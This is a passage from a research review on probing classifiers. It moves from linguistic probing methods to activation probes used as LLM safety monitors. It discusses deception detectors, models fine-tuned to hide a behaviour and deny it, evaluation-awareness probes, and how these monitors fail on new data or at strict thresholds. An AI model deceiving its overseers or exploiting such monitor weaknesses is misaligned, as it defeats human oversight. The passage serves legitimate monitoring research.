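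A probe is tested on one dataset of labeled examples, which may represent the property poorly. The encoders being compared also usually differ in their training text, so a result applies to particular trained models and not to their architectures. Researchers have to choose the properties in advance, usually from those with existing annotations, which are often in English. A probe therefore can't reveal a distinction that nobody thought to label. In 2020, Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to avoid this limit by having a probe learn its own categories. It found familiar ones, such as whether a word refers to a person, and some that standard datasets don't annotate.

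Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to justify, but that better controls make relative claims possible, such as the claim that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. He found few cases in which probing had led to a better model. In one, researchers built a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and passage separately, partly because probes had found mostly local information in those layers.

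### Control tasks and selectivity

The two most widely adopted remedies address the choice of classifier. One is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence. "Book" might be labeled an adverb in both "She will book a flight" and "She lent me the book". A probe has to memorize these labels, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

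The table gives results in percent for part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
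| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so the usual probes were much larger than this task needed. Dropout didn't make the probe more selective. The large probe also made mistakes that the linear one mostly avoided, such as labeling "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo itself may not represent.

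Selectivity is harder to interpret when the representation changes. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.6 percent, slightly lower than on the first. Its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, but only because accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2 to 65.2 percent. Word identity is evidently harder to decode from the second layer, so the first layer's small lead on the real tags could come from word identity. The higher selectivity doesn't mean that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

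*Probing via Prompting* reports a more serious conflict. Its prompting method had the lowest selectivity of those tested, but a comparison with random models gave the opposite result. Control tasks are also designed for properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

### Description length

Two probes can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of effort, and description length measures that effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three.

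Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the code also has to cover the cost of learning one. In the online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

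where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two versions gave similar results.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9 percent on random tags, but the online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones. On the context-free layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

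Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of ELMo's first and second layers when they were ranked by accuracy, but description length always gave the same order. It still depends on the probing data, and it measures how easily a probe learns a property, not how easily the network's later layers can use it.

### The case against simple probes

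Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains with it. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy is never below it. Suppose H(T) is 3.5 bits, and the cross-entropy on new examples is 0.8 bits for a linear probe and 0.5 for a larger one. The linear probe then gives a lower bound of 2.7 bits on the information the vector holds about the label, and the larger probe raises that bound to 3.0. The most accurate probe always gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask whether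 a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

Under their definition, BERT's vectors can't hold more information about a label than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. If different sentences always get different vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much as the sentence. The same would be true of most untrained networks, so mutual information can't explain what training adds. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

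They also compared BERT's vectors with a control that kept only the identity of the word. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and for dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent. In theory BERT can't hold less information than this control, but the estimated gain is the difference between the results of two imperfect probes and can come out too low. The lack of a gain in six languages may therefore partly reflect how well the probes fit the data.

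The two sides are answering different questions. The most accurate probe is best for testing whether a vector holds any information about a property, but testing whether training has made that property easy to extract requires accounting for the probe's effort. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues later proposed reporting accuracy for probes of varying complexity, an approach Belinkov's review also covers.

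### The rules and how well researchers kept them

Later researchers inherited these working rules:

- Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe doesn't change the representations.
- Report a lexical baseline and a random-encoder baseline.
- Justify the probe's capacity, for example with a control task, a description length or results for several sizes of probe.
- Repeat the experiment with different random seeds and report how much the results vary.
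- Add behavioral or causal evidence before claiming that the network uses the property.
- Claim only decodability on the basis of a probe alone.

Researchers most consistently followed the first rule, freezing the weights, which Belinkov and Glass already described as part of the typical method. They were less consistent about baselines. Conneau et al. and Tenney et al. compared their encoders with both word vectors and random networks, but other studies reported only a majority baseline or one of these two comparisons.

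Few early studies justified the capacity of their probes, which often had hidden layers with hundreds of units. Zhu and colleagues found that researchers also had no quantitative method for choosing the size of a probing dataset, and that common datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Studies also paid too little attention to random seeds. Several had ranked ELMo's first layer above its second for parts of speech, but in Voita and Titov's experiments the difference was so small that a new seed could reverse it.

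Researchers ignored the last two rules most often. Most studies of BERT examined what information it encodes without testing whether the model uses that information. Belinkov also found that papers described good probe scores as signs of quality, readability or usability, often without defining these terms. Even the Primer lists probing results under the heading "What knowledge does BERT have?"

Control tasks are still in use, but not always in their original form. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as assigning random labels to inputs, which omits the requirement that every occurrence of a word keep the same label. If each occurrence got its own random label, a probe could not memorize anything that would help on new sentences. Every probe would then score near chance on the control, and even one that could memorize a lot would look selective.

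*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, using ten shuffles and three model seeds. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels only match a baseline that predicts each label from its position, so position doesn't explain the real probes' nearly perfect scores on two of the three tasks. But this control doesn't measure how much the probes memorize words.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer to the original design. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the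 real labels within each position to test whether the probe can distinguish successful states from failed ones at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

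## What carried over to probing large language models for safety

Researchers used the probes described so far to study what a network encodes about language. Since about 2022, they have used the same design on large language models to detect things a developer might act on, such as false statements, deception, harmful requests and signs that the model can tell a test from ordinary use. A probe that monitors a model has to classify individual conversations, so the researcher must also choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about monitors for Google's models, traces this use back to the diagnostic probes of Alain and Bengio. The main advantage of probes is that they add very little computation, because the model already computes its internal vectors (now usually called activations). A second language model would have to process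 the whole conversation again.

### Truth probes and negation

A language model may give a false answer even though its activations distinguish the true answer from the false one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this distinction without labels, because human labels would pass on human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A linear probe gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Since exactly one of them is true, training minimizes the average of

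(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the mean activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't just detect the word "yes".

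CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a logistic regression trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The other models mostly resisted the misleading questions, so the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a model is misled comes from UnifiedQA alone.

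*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on LLaMA-30b, using simple facts and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, and 50 is the minimum because the evaluation picks the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false". The probe had mostly learned to detect "not". In the last layer, it gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. A probe that detects only negation would satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly, as would one that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed.

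Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labeled statements about animals, cities and other topics, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell, but the labels did not solve the problem. A last-layer probe was right 82.6 percent of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training, but only 40.8 percent of the time on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that detects whether the words in a statement belong together would behave like this, because "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" contains the same associated words as the true version. Probes trained on the original facts and on negated statements about companies were still right only 53 to 60 percent of the time on the negated facts, depending on the layer.

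### Simple linear probes

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) addressed these failures with cleaner data and simpler probes. Marks and Tegmark used templates to write true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated or reversed versions of each. To choose which activations to probe, they gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Activations at the end of the sentence strongly affected whether the model called the statement true, so they probed the activations at the final punctuation mark in layer 15.

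Their simplest probe has no weights to optimize, because its direction is just the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This can differ from the direction that classifies best. Suppose an activation is t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that varies widely. The direction (1, −1) cancels f and recovers t exactly, so a logistic regression will tend toward it. The difference in means is (2, 0), which is better for changing only the truth value. Adding it to a false statement's activation makes t equal to 1 and leaves f unchanged, while adding (1, −1) makes t equal to 1 but also lowers f by 1.

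Both kinds of probe transferred well between topics in the larger models. After training on statements comparing the size of two numbers, they labeled statements about Spanish words with over 95 percent accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at labeling statements where the true ones were improbable. For example, the model tends to complete "The city of Paris is not in" with "France", which makes the statement false. The truth probes therefore detected more than the plausibility of the text.

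The two probe types had similar accuracy on the Spanish words, but their effects on the model could differ widely. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each direction and scored the change in the model's answers from 0 (no effect) to 1 (false statements treated as confidently as true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of the simpler probe depends on the model.

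Linear probes remained the standard choice. Hewitt and Liang preferred them because they memorize less, and safety researchers also value them because they take little compute and provide a direction to intervene on. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason such directions exist. They trained a one-layer Transformer on text where true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

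### Deception at a fixed false-positive rate

A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken rather than lying, so detecting lies takes more than a truth probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

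Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an error in how the released code sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2 percent. In their own version, they prompt a model to be honest or deceptive, add the beginning of a factual statement, and train the probe on the last five tokens at one layer. A new reply's score is the average over its tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

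They then compared lies a model is prompted to tell with lies it has learned in training. To study trained lies, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters, to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One version, for example, treats the user as female but says it has no information about the user's gender. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The median for this probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A second probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

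The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so the probe ranked many lies correctly but its threshold was in the wrong place. The first probe also performed near chance when a prompt rather than training produced the same gender behavior, so its failure comes at least partly from the kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which makes training the more likely cause of its decline. Model capability doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Across 31 models, both probes did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable.

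A probe with a high AUROC can also detect poorly at the threshold a monitor would need. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on records of Gemini models carrying out tasks with tools. It runs the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes that model's activations at layer 27. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive records at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and 18.9 percent at 1 percent.

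These rates matter because deception is presumably rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive and the rates apply to whole conversations. At the stricter threshold, the probe flags 19 of the 100 deceptive conversations and 999 honest ones. At the looser threshold, it flags 57 deceptive conversations and 1,998 honest ones. A developer who can run a slower second check on every flagged conversation may accept this, but a flag alone is weak evidence that a conversation is deceptive. The accuracy scores common in earlier probing studies, usually measured on data with far more balanced classes, would not have revealed this problem.

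### Layer sweeps

Researchers still train a probe at every layer to find the best one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trains probes on six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, 480 probes in total, to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use (deployment). The researchers kept the best probe from each training set, judged by AUROC on one dataset, and tested these six further. The further tests are necessary because the best of 80 scores is partly luck. They also compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

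The best layer to probe is often near the middle, as Peters and colleagues found in much smaller networks. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a comparison of 35 models, probes for the same distinction peaked at a median depth of 46 percent. The highest AUROC was 0.86, at layer 6 of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies a similar sweep to 11 models and concludes that the depth shifts with scale, so a layer chosen for a small model may not suit a larger one.

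Some newer detectors use several layers instead of choosing one. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six fixed depths, from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model. Cooney and colleagues also recommend trying several layers together. Their best single-layer probe on the large model GLM 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies, even after extensive tuning.

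### A baseline that counts words

For harmful requests, the equivalent of a lexical baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used one to find out why probes for harmful requests fail on new data. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, trained on the last token's activation in the last layer. The training data combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval. The table gives percent accuracies on held-out examples from the same sources and on three new datasets, one harmless and two harmful.

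| Model | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The probe on Gemma-3-4b detected 29.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench, all of which are harmful, and flagged 15.4 percent of Dolly's harmless requests. When trained on a different set of harmful questions, it detected 7.5 percent of HarmBench. Because each new dataset has only one class, these figures depend on the threshold, and the study reports no AUROC to show whether a better threshold could help.

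The word-count baseline was a naive Bayes classifier trained on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples. With single words and pairs, it was 84 to 100 percent accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, and usually above 95. The probe's 99.6 percent is therefore little evidence that it detects harmfulness, because a classifier could separate these datasets by vocabulary alone. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on data from the training sources, so it doesn't show whether word counts would fail as badly as the probe on HarmBench. It also doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words.

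Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Gemma-3-4b probe trained with AdvBench classified only 24.4 percent of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 82.7 percent, so the probe had evidently learned how AdvBench requests are phrased. Individual words also misled probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

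Choosing another layer did not help. On Gemma-3-4b, probes on the first, middle and last layers scored between 24.0 and 38.4 percent on AdvBench. The first-layer probe already had 94.2 percent accuracy on familiar data, although at that depth the model has done little processing to combine the meaning of the whole prompt into the last token's activation. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4b directly whether HarmBench requests were harmful, it answered correctly 98.5 percent of the time. The model can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a probe trained on one pair of datasets could tell those datasets apart using an easier distinction.

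### Confounded datasets and test awareness

Prompt format is an especially obvious confound for test awareness, because many benchmark questions offer four lettered answers, while ordinary users write free-form messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by building prompts for all four combinations of structured or free-form format and test or deployment context. The structured test prompts came from published benchmarks, and the free-form deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. A language model rewrote ShareGPT messages in benchmark format to produce the structured deployment prompts. The free-form "test" prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue dataset.

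Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on structured test prompts and free-form deployment prompts, matched for length, and the paired probe on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe labeled as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
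|---|---|---|---|
| Test, structured | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, free-form | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, free-form | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, structured | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe detected format almost perfectly but did not detect context at all. Rewriting deployment prompts in a formal academic tone without adding the benchmark structure had almost no effect, so layout mattered more than style.

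The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize lines from MuTual or rewritten ShareGPT messages. The opening line of a dialogue is also a questionable example of a test, and Devbunova calls it an approximation. Applying the paired probe to free-form tests from a new source would be a stronger check.

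Another remedy is to write matched pairs of prompts, much like the minimal pairs that probing studies of grammar had used for years. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs that describe the same task as either a test or a real request, with the same style, length and topic, and applies it to four separate datasets. The prompts in each pair still differ in the wording that marks one as a test, so a probe could learn to recognize such phrases and miss tests that lack them.

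### Must the model use what a monitor detects?

Probing studies of BERT usually tried to find out what a model had learned, so detecting a property the model didn't use could mislead them. When a probe is used as a monitor, it may not matter whether the probed feature helped cause a deception, as long as the probe's score is reliably high when the model deceives someone. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors, meaning that they could be useful as one of several auditing tools even if they detect only something correlated with lying, such as general misbehavior.

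*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives the best support for this view. It trains probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. On varied real-world datasets unlike the training data, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and they used a small fraction of the compute. The study proposes using the probes as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive check. This result doesn't depend on whether the model uses the probed feature.

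Requiring that a model use the information a probe detects could also rule out a good monitor. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that adding the test-versus-deployment direction to one layer barely changed the behavior of three models, with a difference in AUC of at most 0.017. A probe could still use that direction to sort prompts. The models may also use the information despite the small effect, since other layers may carry it. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues in which removing one direction from a model trained to behave differently in tests did suppress that behavior.

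The argument for requiring that a model use the feature a probe detects is that a correlation can fail to hold on new data. If a model cannot deceive without computing a certain feature, that feature must be present in every deception, including kinds researchers have no examples of. A feature that merely accompanies deception in the training data, such as a phrase or a format, may be absent from other deceptions. The probes in *False Sense of Security* correlated very closely with harmfulness on the original datasets, but less closely on different ones.

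However, showing that a model uses a direction is not enough to identify what the probe detects, and a direction that works in an intervention can still be a poor truth monitor on other data. Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 at making LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, almost as high as the 0.77 for the direction learned from statements about cities. Probes for likely text were poor at detecting truth in general, but truth and probability were strongly correlated (r = 0.95) on the Spanish statements used in this experiment, which may explain why the intervention worked.

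A monitor can therefore rely on a feature that the model doesn't use, but a high score on familiar data isn't enough to show that the monitor works. Its developer also has to test it on new topics, formats and kinds of misconduct, at the threshold it will use in deployment. Evidence from interventions such as amnesic probing can add confidence where those tests can't cover every case.

The requirement is stricter for a claim about what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following a proposal by Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say a representation of truth must carry information about truth, be used by the model, and be capable of being wrong. Cooney and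 colleagues' strong hope is that detectors could support high-confidence claims about beliefs, for example that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Such claims need this kind of evidence, and Cooney and colleagues consider them far out of reach for current methods.

### Labels for deception

Part-of-speech probes could use labels from treebanks. Annotators decided that "book" was a noun by reading the sentence, without knowing anything about the network, and most of their decisions were uncontroversial. Truth is harder to label. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" as an example of a statement with no clear truth value. If researchers leave out all such statements, a probe can fit the data without distinguishing what is true from what is easy to verify.

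Whether a reply is a lie depends on the model as well as the sentence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its labels from the Liars' Bench dataset, where a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and point out that everyday usage also requires an intention to deceive. A model playing a character might sincerely adopt the character's false belief, and its answer would then be a lie under the Liars' Bench definition but not under Cooney and colleagues' definition.

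Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that deception doesn't require a lie. Some of the three open models tested reliably misled their audience without stating anything false. A detector trained only on false statements has no examples of this kind of deception.

Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee correct labels either. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or learned the response without any belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained for such experiments and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One model, trained to treat the user as female, still assumed a male user 23 percent of the time on new tasks. A low detection score on such a model might mean that the probe failed or that the model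 wasn't lying.

Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs in their own models by keeping only training examples whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also checked some of the models on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. But establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test sets only from lies they already have some way to detect. This favors detectors that use the same evidence. A language model that judged the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, well above either probe, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.
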